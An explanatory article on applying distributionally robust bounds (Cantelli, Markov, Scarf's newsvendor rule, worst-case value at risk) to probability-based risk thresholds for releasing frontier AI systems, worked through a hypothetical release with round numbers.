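# Robust decision rules for AI risk thresholds when the distribution of harm is uncertain

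## Risk thresholds for AI and what is known about the harm

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm that an organisation will accept from an activity. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system exceeds the threshold, the developer may not release it without further safeguards. Applying the threshold requires an estimate of how likely the harm is, and these estimates are poor for the most capable AI systems. With a robust decision rule, the decision-maker therefore checks whether the risk would stay within the limit under every probability distribution that fits the evidence, including the least favourable one. Most of the mathematics comes from operations research and decision theory, where it was applied to problems such as how much stock a shop should order. Its use for AI releases is recent, and few publications deal with it.

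### A harm limit and a tolerance

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, could adopt risk thresholds, which aviation and nuclear power have long used. In its example threshold, releasing a system must not increase by more than Y percentage points the chance that cybercriminals use it to cause X amount of economic damage.

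X is the harm limit, written ℓ: the amount of harm that the threshold treats as unacceptable. Y is the tolerance, written α: the highest acceptable probability that harm reaches ℓ. If H stands for the harm that a release causes over some fixed period, the threshold is the condition

P(H ≥ ℓ) ≤ α.

Some thresholds consist of several such pairs, with a lower tolerated probability for a larger harm. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear regulator accepts a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents with 10 deaths and divides it by 100 each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion a year. A threshold can also limit the expected harm, which is the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Under such a limit, a certain loss of $1 million counts the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion, because the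 expected loss is $1 million in both cases.

The two numbers mean little until someone specifies what they cover. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think twelve months would suit the business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so its harm would fall outside that period. Where a danger exists without AI, as cyberattacks do, they would usually count only the increase that the AI system causes, measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is a far larger harm than 5% more deaths from sharks. It also matters whether a limit applies to each type of danger or to all of them together. US regulators of rocket launches used to apply a limit of 30 in a million separately to explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with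 a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which left the total allowed risk roughly unchanged.

Most thresholds in AI policy are based on computing power or capabilities, which stand in for risk. A compute threshold is a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A capability threshold is set by what a model can do, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to acquire a biological weapon. Computing power is easy to measure but a very rough guide to danger. Capabilities are a closer guide and can still be tested, but the same capability may do a great deal of harm or almost none, depending on who gets access to the model and how well society has prepared. A developer who considers only what a model could do leaves out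 the likelihood of harm, which is half of the definition of risk.

The term "risk threshold" has no settled meaning. OpenAI's 2023 framework used it for limits defined by what a model can do, which Koessler and colleagues class as capability thresholds. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and letting them inform decisions but not determine them while risk estimates remain unreliable.

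### Thresholds in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used such numbers for decades, and their figures give a sense of scale. In the United States, any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. The figure appears in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular that replaced one from 1988, and it goes back to the Concorde programme. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the aim is less than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

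An aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours, so nobody can check a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour by observation. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a hidden fault with a probability of 4 in 1,000 has to coincide with a second failure whose probability during the flight is 2.5 in 10 million, and the product is one in a billion. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent, so the agency also wants a search for common causes. Even then, it considers a calculation alone generally insufficient because the analysis is uncertain.

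British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between these limits, the risk is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. The consultation draft of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps both figures. It also has a limit of the form P(H ≥ ℓ) ≤ α for accidents at one site, where ℓ is 100 deaths and the two tolerances for α are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Inspectors use these figures as guidance, but the figures have no legal force of their own. ONR expects operators to compare them with a realistic or best estimate of the risk, which assumes that a reasonable best estimate exists.

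None of these figures can be applied to AI unchanged. Regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion. AI developers lack an agreed number and, more importantly, a list of parts with measured failure rates like the one aircraft engineers have.

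### Risk and ambiguity

Economists say a decision-maker faces risk when they know the probabilities, and ambiguity when they know them only in part or not at all. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the mathematics of decisions under ambiguity, traces the distinction to books that John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight published in 1921. The best-known illustration of the distinction is a 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg.

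Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 balls, each red or blue, in an unknown mix. You choose an urn and win a prize if a ball of your colour is drawn from it. Many people prefer the urn with the known mix when they bet on red, and also when they bet on blue. No single probability can explain both choices. You would have to think that the other urn has less than an even chance of giving red and less than an even chance of giving blue, but the two chances must add up to one. People who choose this way are avoiding the ambiguity itself, which is called ambiguity aversion.

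An ambiguity set is the set of all probability distributions that fit what the decision-maker knows. For the unknown urn it has 101 members, one for each possible number of red balls from 0 to 100. The worst distribution is the member under which a given option does worst, so it depends on the option. For a bet on red it is the urn with no red balls, and for a bet on blue it is the urn with no blue balls. Information helps by removing members from the set. If you learn that there are at least 30 balls of each colour, 41 mixtures remain, and the lowest possible chance of winning rises from zero to 30%.

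Kuhn and colleagues set out the general problem as follows. Each decision has a loss that depends on uncertain quantities. For each decision, one finds the member of the ambiguity set with the highest expected loss, and then picks the decision for which this highest value is lowest. A risk threshold fits into the same scheme if the loss counts as 1 when harm reaches the limit and 0 when it does not, because the expected value of that loss is simply the probability P(H ≥ ℓ). The robust version of the threshold is therefore

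the largest value of P(H ≥ ℓ), over all distributions P in the ambiguity set, must not exceed α.

An ordinary threshold tests the same inequality under one best guess, the nominal distribution. A robust threshold gives the same result if its set of distributions contains only the nominal one, and widening the set can make it stricter. If the set included every conceivable distribution, no system could pass, because at least one distribution would make the harm certain. A usable rule therefore needs a set between these extremes and a reason for where its boundary is drawn.

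### Why the harm from AI is ambiguous

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found few past incidents from which to estimate the probability of harm from AI. The shortage is worst for the rare and very large harms that thresholds are meant to prevent. To be 95% confident that a harm has a yearly probability below 1 in 1,000, one would need about 3,000 years without a single case, all under the same conditions. Developers replace a model long before then, and an old model's clean record is weak evidence about a new one with different abilities and users.

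In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to the pace of the technology. They add that most AI risk management standards were written when AI systems were built for narrow tasks. Estimates for frontier systems must therefore rest mostly on models of how harm might occur and on expert judgement, both of which Koessler and colleagues regard as less reliable than incident data. Researchers have a poor understanding of how these systems work and why they fail. Some routes to harm may not have been identified, which makes the problem harder than Ellsberg's urn, where the possible colours were known.

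Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. A company and a regulator could therefore honestly write down quite different ambiguity sets for the same release. A company also has a commercial interest in a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that the subjectivity of the process leaves room to produce one. Asking for a set of distributions makes it harder to rely on one convenient guess, but the temptation to aim for a low estimate remains because someone still has to choose the set.

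### Two meanings of "the risk distribution"

"Risk distribution" can mean two things, and confusing them leads to wrong answers. One is the distribution of the amount of harm, which gives the probability of each possible outcome, measured for example in dollars. The other is a distribution of opinion about the probability of one particular catastrophe, which shows the probabilities that experts consider plausible and how much support each one has.

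Take a catastrophe that would cost exactly $1 billion, and ask ten experts how likely it is in the year after a release. On one panel all ten answer 1 in 1,000. On another panel nine answer zero and one answers 1 in 100. The average is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, but opinion on the unanimous panel has no spread at all, while on the divided panel it has a standard deviation of 3 in 1,000. (The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average, and its square is the variance.)

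A decision-maker who gives each expert equal weight arrives at the same distribution of harm from either panel, with a 1 in 1,000 probability of losing $1 billion and no loss otherwise. Its mean is $1 million and its standard deviation is about $31.6 million. Agreement among the experts doesn't reduce the standard deviation, which comes from the difference between a year with the catastrophe and a year without it. Anyone who used the spread of opinion in a formula meant for the spread of harm would be using the wrong quantity, and with the unanimous panel would conclude that no uncertainty remained.

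The disagreement still matters to a decision-maker who treats each expert's answer as a separate member of the ambiguity set instead of averaging the answers. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the unanimous panel's answer just passes. The divided panel fails because its highest estimate of the probability is 1 in 100, ten times the tolerance. When a release rule (a rule that turns an estimate of harm and its uncertainty into a decision to release or withhold) uses a mean and a variance, they are the mean and variance of the amount of harm.

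### A hypothetical release

A single invented example with round numbers makes the rules easier to compare. In it, a developer wants to release a model and has estimated the harm that the release would cause over one year.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly harm | μ | $10 million |
| Standard deviation of yearly harm | σ | $50 million |
| Harm limit | ℓ | $1 billion |
| Tolerance | α | 1 in 1,000 |

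The tolerance is looser than any of the aviation and nuclear figures, although those limit accidents and deaths rather than dollars. Estimating the mean and standard deviation is itself difficult, but we assume for now that both are correct and that the developer knows nothing else about the harm. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution with this mean and variance, and we call it the mean-variance set.

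The distributions in this set differ widely. In one of them, the release does no harm with probability 25 in 26 and costs $260 million with probability 1 in 26. This gives the required mean of $10 million and standard deviation of $50 million, and the harm never comes near the $1 billion limit. If the developer knew that this was the true distribution, the release would easily meet the threshold. But other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation give some probability to harm of $1 billion or more, and the developer can't rule them out. To decide whether the system may be released, the developer has to find the largest probability of such harm across the whole set and check whether it is at most 1 in 1,000.

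## The worst distribution with a given mean and variance, and the release rule it gives

Shopkeepers face a similar problem when they order stock before knowing the demand for it. If they order too much, they are left with goods they can't sell, and if they order too little, they lose sales. The economist Herbert Scarf studied this problem in his 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, assuming that the shop knows only the mean and variance of demand. For each possible order, he found the distribution with that mean and variance that gives the lowest expected profit. He then chose the order for which this lowest expected profit is highest. Kuhn and colleagues write that Scarf is commonly credited with pioneering this approach to decisions.

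Suppose mean demand is 100 units with a standard deviation of 40, and the shop buys the item at $2 and sells it at $10. Scarf's formula, which we derive below, gives an order of 130 units. The worst distribution for that order has a demand of 80 units with probability 80% and 180 units with probability 20%, and the expected profit under it is $640. Every other distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives at least as much. An order of 100 units would guarantee only $600. If the item costs the shop $8, the best order falls to 70 units, because each unsold unit then loses $8 while each missed sale forgoes only $2 of profit.

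The developer in our example knows the mean and variance of harm, just as Scarf's shop knows the mean and variance of demand. But the threshold applies to a probability rather than an expected profit, so the developer first needs a bound on P(H ≥ ℓ).

### An upper bound on the probability of large harm

This bound is older than Scarf's work. It is usually named after Francesco Paolo Cantelli, who published it in 1928, although it goes back to work by Pafnuty Chebyshev in 1874. The derivation is short.

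Pick any number b below ℓ and consider the function

q(H) = ((H − b) / (ℓ − b))².

Because q is a square, it is never negative. It equals 1 when harm is exactly ℓ and is larger than 1 when harm exceeds ℓ. So q is at least 1 whenever harm reaches the limit, and at least 0 the rest of the time. It follows that the average value of q is at least as large as the probability that harm reaches the limit, whatever the distribution looks like. This average depends only on the mean and the variance, because the average of (H − b)² is σ² + (μ − b)². Therefore

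P(H ≥ ℓ) ≤ (σ² + (μ − b)²) / (ℓ − b)².

The inequality holds for every b below ℓ, so we can choose the b that makes the right-hand side smallest. If ℓ is above the mean, setting the derivative to zero gives b = μ − σ²/(ℓ − μ). Inserting this value and simplifying gives Cantelli's bound:

P(H ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

In the example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, the bound is 2,500 / (2,500 + 990²), which is 0.254%, or about 1 in 393.

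Setting b equal to the mean, instead of minimising, gives Chebyshev's simpler bound σ²/(ℓ − μ)². In the example this is 0.255%, hardly any worse than Cantelli's bound. The difference is larger for limits close to the mean. At one standard deviation above the mean, the simpler bound is 100% and therefore useless, while Cantelli's is 50%. If ℓ is at or below the mean, no useful bound exists, because under some distributions in the set harm is almost certain to reach ℓ.

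Cantelli's bound depends only on how many standard deviations the limit lies above the mean. In the example this is 990/50 = 19.8, so the bound is 1/(1 + 19.8²). Kuhn and colleagues prove a more general version, due to Marshall and Olkin, for several uncertain quantities at once. It has the same form, but a distance in several dimensions replaces the number of standard deviations.

### The distribution that reaches the bound

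A valid upper bound can still be too high, if no distribution comes near it. Cantelli's bound is exact, and the derivation shows why. The average of q equals the probability of reaching the limit only if q never takes any value other than 0 and 1, and if it takes the value 1 only when harm reaches the limit. Harm must then always be either b or ℓ. The mean fixes how the probability divides between these two amounts, which leaves a single distribution:

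- harm of ℓ, with probability σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²);
- harm of μ − σ²/(ℓ − μ), with the remaining probability.

In the example, this distribution puts 0.254% on harm of $1 billion and 99.746% on harm of about $7.5 million. The rare outcome contributes about $2.5 million to the required mean of $10 million, and the common one contributes about $7.5 million. Nearly all of the variance comes from the rare outcome. Since 0.254% is about two and a half times the tolerance of 0.1%, the release fails the threshold.

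The abstract of *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* repeats statisticians' long-standing criticism that only "pathological distributions" reach Chebyshev's bound, and that they do so by relying on the assumption that outcomes have no upper limit. The point about upper limits does not apply to the example. The worst distribution contains no harm above $1 billion, so the developer would get the same bound after proving that harm can never exceed that amount.

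The first half is stronger, because it is hard to believe that harm could be $7.5 million or $1 billion but nothing in between. Kuhn and colleagues agree that sets defined by a mean and a variance always include some implausible distributions, and say that a decision-maker with ample historical data can safely rule these out. A developer releasing a new kind of AI system doesn't have such data. The general pattern of a modest cost in almost every year and a catastrophe in a few also fits fairly naturally with the harms that risk thresholds are meant to prevent. Someone confident that the distribution has a single peak can use a smaller set of distributions, which lowers the bound.

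### The release rule

With Cantelli's bound, the robust threshold becomes

σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²) ≤ α.

Multiplying out and rearranging gives (ℓ − μ)² ≥ σ²(1 − α)/α. Taking square roots and moving the mean to the other side turns the threshold into a release rule:

release only if μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) ≤ ℓ.

The second term on the left is the safety margin, the minimum distance the rule requires between the mean harm and the harm limit. For a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the square root is 31.6, so the limit must be at least 31.6 standard deviations above the mean. In the example, the safety margin is about $1,580 million and the left-hand side is about $1,590 million. The limit is $1,000 million, so the rule again requires withholding the system. With the same mean, the standard deviation would have to fall from $50 million to about $31 million for the system to pass.

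The margin is proportional to the standard deviation and grows roughly as 1/√α as the tolerance α shrinks. Making the tolerance ten times stricter multiplies the margin by a little over three, and a hundred times stricter by about ten.

El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003), in *Worst-Case Value-At-Risk and Robust Portfolio Optimization*, were among the first to derive the left-hand side of this rule, for investors who want to limit portfolio losses. The same mathematics applies to AI systems, as long as the developer can state the mean and variance of the harm.

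A release can cause several kinds of harm, just as a portfolio can hold many assets. Suppose the expected harm of $10 million in our example consists of fraud and damage to computer systems, each with a mean of $5 million and a standard deviation of about $35.4 million. If the two harms are uncorrelated, their variances add up and the total has a standard deviation of $50 million, as before. If they always rise and fall together, their standard deviations add up instead, to about $70.7 million, and the left-hand side of the rule rises from $1,590 million to about $2,245 million. A developer who estimates each harm separately and ignores the correlation can therefore set too small a margin.

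Any distribution of the total with the right mean and variance is compatible with the means, variances and correlations of the parts, provided that nothing else restricts the parts. This follows from a 2007 result by Popescu that Kuhn and colleagues present. For a limit on total harm, the developer can therefore work with the total alone.

### Harm that cannot be negative

The mean-variance set includes distributions in which harm is sometimes negative, meaning that the release does some good. If H counts only damage, these distributions are impossible, and removing them may lower the bound.

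Requiring harm to be nonnegative changes the bound only if the smaller of the two outcomes in the worst distribution, μ − σ²/(ℓ − μ), is negative. That outcome is zero or more exactly when ℓ is at least (μ² + σ²)/μ, which is $260 million in the example. The actual limit is $1 billion, so the worst distribution contains no negative harm and stays in the set, and the bound remains 0.254%.

A lower limit gives a different result. With a limit of $100 million, Cantelli's bound is 23.6%, but the distribution that reaches it needs a harm of about −$17.8 million in all the other cases. Once we exclude negative harm, a better bound is available from the mean alone. Harm of at least ℓ with probability P contributes at least ℓ × P to the mean, and the other outcomes can't subtract anything. So ℓ × P is at most μ, which gives Markov's inequality:

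P(H ≥ ℓ) ≤ μ/ℓ.

For a limit of $100 million this is 10%, less than half of Cantelli's figure. At $260 million both bounds are 1 in 26. The distribution that reaches both is the one from the end of the previous section, with no harm in 25 cases out of 26 and harm of $260 million in the remaining one.

For harm thresholds between μ and (μ² + σ²)/μ, Markov's bound is the best possible, even for someone who also knows the variance. The simplest distribution with a 10% chance of $100 million, and no harm otherwise, has a standard deviation of only $30 million instead of the required $50 million, but a very small chance of a very large harm can supply the missing variance. For example, a release could cause $100 billion of harm with a probability of about 1.6 in 10 million, $100 million with a probability of 9.984%, and no harm otherwise. The mean is again $10 million and the standard deviation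 $50 million, and the probability of reaching $100 million is just under 10%. Because harm has no upper limit here, increasing the largest harm further can bring that probability as close to 10% as one likes.

*Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory* (Bertsimas and Popescu, 1999) covers a larger family of such bounds. It uses optimisation to find the best bound on the probability that an uncertain quantity falls in a given set, when some of its moments (the averages of its powers, from which the mean and variance follow) are known. It also studies how hard the best bounds are to compute.

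For harm that can't be negative, the best bound is the smaller of Markov's and Cantelli's. A system therefore passes the robust threshold if either μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) is at most ℓ or μ is at most αℓ. The second condition doesn't depend on the variance. In the example, it requires a mean harm of at most $1 million, because a mean that low rules out a probability above 0.1% of losing $1 billion.

The table shows how much each of the four quantities would have to change for the developer to reach a "release" decision if the other three stayed the same.

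| Quantity | Value in the example | Value at which the release just passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $50 million | $31.3 million |
| Mean | $10 million | $1 million |
| Harm limit | $1 billion | $1.59 billion |
| Tolerance | 0.1% | 0.254% |

Better safeguards or evidence might change the first two quantities. The last two express how much harm society will accept, and a developer who adjusts them to let a system pass has abandoned the threshold.

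### The average harm in the worst cases

A limit on P(H ≥ ℓ) treats a harm of $1 billion and a harm of $50 billion alike, since both are at least ℓ. Many banks and insurers use measures that also account for the size of the largest losses.

The quantile and the expected shortfall both describe the most harmful 0.1% of possible outcomes, measured by probability. The quantile, which people in finance call value at risk (VaR), is the lowest harm in this group. The expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average harm in the group. If a release has a 0.05% chance of causing $10 billion in harm and otherwise causes none, half of the group consists of harmless outcomes, so the quantile is zero, while the expected shortfall is $5 billion.

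The expected shortfall is never below the quantile, so one would expect it to give a stricter release rule. Over the mean-variance set, however, the highest possible values of the two are equal:

worst-case quantile = worst-case expected shortfall = μ + σ√((1 − α)/α).

Kuhn and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Zymler and co-authors with discovering this equality. The formula above holds because the variance limits how far the average of the worst cases, m, can lie from the mean. A group of outcomes with probability α and average harm m contributes at least α(m − μ)² to the variance. The remaining outcomes must average less than μ to keep the overall mean at μ, which adds a little more. The two contributions sum to (m − μ)²α/(1 − α), which can't exceed σ². Solving for the largest possible m gives the formula.

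In the example, an average harm of $2 billion in the worst 0.1% of cases would require a variance of at least 3,960 (in millions of dollars squared), but the variance is only 2,500. The highest average possible with that variance is $1.59 billion. Reaching it requires all of the variance to come from the gap between the worst 0.1% of cases and the rest, with no variation within either group. Harm in the worst 0.1% of cases is then always $1.59 billion, so its lowest value and its average are equal.

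A regulator who limits the average harm in the worst 0.1% of cases to $1 billion therefore gets the same release rule as one who limits the probability of a $1 billion harm to 0.1%. Under a single known distribution, the first regulator would usually be stricter. The two rules are the same in the robust version because a distribution with very large harms beyond the limit must give them a lower probability to keep the variance at σ².

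### The expected harm above a limit

A regulator may also want to know how much harm to expect above a certain level a. This quantity, written E[(H − a)⁺], is the average of H − a over all cases, counting it as zero when the harm H does not exceed a. It is also the expected payout of an insurer who promises to pay for all damage above a.

Scarf needed the same quantity for his shop, where it is the expected demand that the stock can't meet. His bound on it is

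E[(H − a)⁺] ≤ ½(√(σ² + (a − μ)²) − (a − μ)).

The bound holds because the excess of H over a is half the sum of the distance between H and a and the difference H − a. These two terms are equal when harm is above a and cancel when it is below. The average difference is μ − a, and the average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, which is √(σ² + (a − μ)²). Half the sum of these two values is the bound. A distribution reaches it if harm is always the same distance from a, so the worst distribution again has two points, one below a and one equally far above it.

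For the level of $1 billion, the bound is about $0.63 million a year. An insurer who knew only the mean and variance could therefore be sure that covering all harm above that level would cost no more than this on average, although the payout in a single year might be enormous. In the worst distribution, harm is about $1.991 billion with probability 0.064% and about $8.7 million otherwise.

This distribution would pass the developer's threshold, because 0.064% is below the tolerance of 0.1%. The distribution that fails the threshold by the widest margin, which puts a 0.254% probability on exactly $1 billion, would cost the insurer nothing, because harm never goes above $1 billion. So a stress test built from one worst distribution can miss a danger that a different measure of harm would reveal. Kuhn and colleagues also point out that Scarf's worst distribution changes whenever the level a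 changes, so one can't find a single worst distribution in advance and use it to compare all the options.

### A reserve, and why it is half as large

A developer could ask how much money to set aside to pay for harm, instead of taking the harm limit as given. This is the shop's problem with the reserve in place of the stock and harm in place of demand. A reserve that is too large ties up money, and one that is too small leaves victims without compensation.

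Suppose each dollar in the reserve costs 1 − β dollars a year, and each dollar of harm that the reserve doesn't cover costs one dollar. If the distribution were known, the cheapest reserve would cover all the harm with probability β. Inventory managers therefore call β the service level. The shop that bought at $2 and sold at $10 had a service level of 80%, because the cost was 20% of the price.

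When only the mean and variance are known, Scarf's approach is to choose the reserve a that makes

(1 − β)a + ½(√(σ² + (a − μ)²) − (a − μ))

as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives (a − μ)/√(σ² + (a − μ)²) = 2β − 1, and solving for a gives

a = μ + σ(2β − 1) / (2√(β(1 − β))).

With β = 0.8 the fraction is 0.75, so the shop with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40 orders 130 units. In the AI example, a service level of 99.9% gives a fraction of 15.8 and a reserve of about $799 million.

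The probability rule multiplies the standard deviation by 31.6 for the same 99.9%, which is about twice as much. The ratio is close to two at other strict levels as well:

| Tolerance (1 − β) | Multiplier in the probability rule | Multiplier in Scarf's reserve | Lowest harm limit that passes | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | 4.92 | $507 million | $256 million |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 15.8 | $1,590 million | $799 million |
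| 0.01% | 100.0 | 50.0 | $5,010 million | $2,510 million |

Both rules involve the same distribution. The worst distribution for a reserve of $799 million puts a probability of 0.1% on harm of $1,590 million and the rest on about $8.4 million. This distribution also gives the worst 0.1% of cases their highest possible average. Scarf's reserve is exactly halfway between the two points, because his worst distribution always has its points equally far from the reserve. The lower point is very close to the mean, so the reserve is about halfway from the mean to the upper point. The probability rule needs a harm limit at the upper point, because some distribution in the set would reach any lower limit with a probability above 0.1%.

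The smaller multiplier is appropriate because the cost of a shortage depends on its size. With a reserve of $799 million, the expected uncovered harm is at most about $0.79 million a year, and a larger reserve would cost more than it saves in the worst case. Under a probability threshold, a harm just above the limit counts the same as one far above it, so partial cover has no value.

It would be a mistake to use Scarf's multiplier in a rule about probabilities, because the reserve can be too small with about four times the probability expected from the service level. At a service level of 99.9%, harm exceeds the reserve with probability 0.1% under Scarf's own worst distribution. But Cantelli's bound for a reserve of $799 million is about 0.4%, and another distribution in the set reaches it. The factor is almost exactly four at every strict service level, because halving the distance from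 the mean roughly quadruples Cantelli's bound.

### Other measures of the tail

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Case Distorted Utility under Moment Ambiguity*, extend Scarf's bound to measures that weight parts of the distribution differently. One example is range value at risk, the average over a chosen band of outcomes, such as the worst 0.1% excluding the worst 0.01%. Narrowing the band to a single point gives the quantile, and extending it to include the worst outcomes gives the expected shortfall. When the band covers all outcomes, the measure is the ordinary average and their formula becomes Scarf's.

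Their formula for the excess over a level has three cases. If the level is low, the worst distribution puts the whole band on its upper point. If the level is very high, the worst-case value is zero, because the variance is too small for any outcome in the band to exceed the level. For levels in between, one has to solve an equation to find how the probability divides between the two points. The worst distribution has only two points in all three cases, but Li and colleagues find worst distributions with three or four points for a measure that combines the quantile with the expected shortfall and adds a penalty above a target. For some smooth measures, the worst distribution is continuous.

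Li and colleagues apply their method to the computing capacity that a provider of generative AI should reserve for answering users' requests. This is a stock-keeping problem much like Scarf's and doesn't involve harm from a release, but their formulas can still be applied to the example. The average excess over $1 billion in the worst 0.1% of cases can be as high as $631 million. Leaving out the top 0.01% of outcomes, which nobody can estimate well, lowers this figure only to about $604 million. The worst distribution for this narrower band has a smaller catastrophe ($1.77 billion instead of $1.99 billion) with a somewhat higher probability (0.080% instead of 0.064%), so most of the excess still falls within the band.

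## How much caution the rule adds

The developer in the example has to withhold the system because, under one distribution with the right mean and variance, the probability of $1 billion in harm is 0.254%. If the true distribution is milder, the rule may have stopped a release that met the threshold. One can judge how strict the rule is by comparing its safety margin with the margin that a single nominal distribution would require, counting the acceptable systems it blocks, or checking whether any realistic system could pass at the chosen tolerance.

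### The safety margin at strict tolerances

The most familiar nominal distribution is the normal distribution, or bell curve. Under it, the harm limit must also lie a certain number of standard deviations above the mean, but that number is much smaller.

| Tolerance | Standard deviations required by the robust rule | Standard deviations required under a normal distribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
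| 1 in 100 | 9.95 | 2.33 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.09 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.72 | 27 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 4.75 | 210 |
| 1 in a billion | 31,600 | 6.00 | 5,300 |

As α shrinks, the robust margin grows in proportion to 1/√α. Outcomes with probability α at a distance d from the mean add about αd² to the variance, and because the variance is fixed, d can grow only in proportion to 1/√α. The margin under a normal distribution grows more slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of 1/α, because the probability of extreme values falls very quickly with distance from the mean.

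At the tolerances used in aviation, the robust rule is almost impossible to satisfy. With the example's standard deviation of $50 million, the lowest harm limit that passes is about $50 billion at a tolerance of 1 in a million and about $1.6 trillion at 1 in a billion. If the limit stays at $1 billion and the mean at $10 million, the standard deviation can be at most $990,000 at the first tolerance and about $31,000 at the second. These are about a tenth and a three-hundredth of the mean, while the example's standard deviation is five times the mean. The alternative condition for harm that can't be negative would require a mean harm of at most $1,000 a year at the first tolerance and $1 a year at the second.

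Aircraft makers can justify such tolerances from the measured failure rates of parts. A mean and a variance contain much less information. When harm varies as much as in the example, no rule based on them alone can support such a strict tolerance.

### The example under a lognormal distribution

The normal distribution describes the harm in the example poorly. It would make harm negative in 42% of cases and give harm of $1 billion a probability below 1 in 10⁸⁶. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of harm follows a bell curve, is more suitable because it makes harm always positive, usually small and occasionally very large. With the example's mean and standard deviation, harm is below about $2 million in half of all years.

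| Quantity | Highest value over the mean-variance set | Value under the lognormal distribution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm of $1 billion or more | 0.254% | 0.028% | 9.2 |
| 99.9% quantile | $1,590 million | $519 million | 3.1 |
| Average harm in the worst 0.1% of cases | $1,590 million | $994 million | 1.6 |
| Expected yearly harm above $1 billion | $0.63 million | $0.22 million | 2.9 |

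If harm is lognormal, the probability of exceeding the limit is about a quarter of the tolerance, so the release easily meets the threshold. The robust rule overstates this probability by a factor of nine, the expected harm above the limit by a factor of three, and the average harm in the worst 0.1% of cases by a factor of 1.6. The lognormal distribution has some very large harms beyond its 99.9th percentile, which raise this last average so much that a regulator who limited it to $1 billion would approve the release with only $6 million to spare.

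The robust rule's safety margin is about three times the lognormal one at tolerances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, five times at 1 in a million and 16 times at 1 in a billion. The ratios are far higher for the normal distribution, so comparing the rule only with that distribution exaggerates how excessive it is when harm is lognormal. At a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the example would fail even under the lognormal distribution, so refusing it under the robust rule would not be a mistake.

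### Acceptable systems that the rule refuses

Suppose developers bring ten systems to a regulator. All have lognormal harm with a mean of $10 million, and their standard deviations are $20 million, $40 million and so on up to $200 million. All ten meet the threshold of a 1 in 1,000 probability of $1 billion in harm, because a lognormal distribution with this mean meets it until the standard deviation reaches about $232 million. The robust rule allows a standard deviation of at most $31.3 million, so it approves only one of the ten.

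The share depends on which systems developers bring, and a group of systems with smaller standard deviations would do better. The nine refusals are also mistakes only if the harm is lognormal, and a regulator who knew that it was would not need the robust rule.

### What Scarf's rule costs a shop

Inventory researchers have measured how much caution Scarf's rule adds by comparing its order with the best order for a known distribution. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, report that Scarf made this comparison himself for demand with a mean and a variance of 50. His orders stayed very close to the best ones under a normal distribution at service levels between 5% and 95%. At 95%, his formula gives 65 units and the normal distribution gives 62, but at 99.9% they give 162 and 72.

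Gallego and Moon (1993) gave a very short proof of Scarf's rule in *The distribution free newsboy problem*. According to Das and colleagues, Gallego and Moon also found that a shop with normally distributed demand loses little profit by following the rule over a large range of service levels.

At moderate service levels, the robust order can be smaller than the order for normal demand. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, reuse one of Gallego and Moon's examples, with a mean demand of 900 units and a standard deviation of 122. If a unit costs 1 to order, an unsold unit costs a further 10.10 and a missed sale costs 15.20, the service level is about 56%. Scarf's rule gives an order of 915 units, compared with 919 for normal demand and 911 for lognormal demand.

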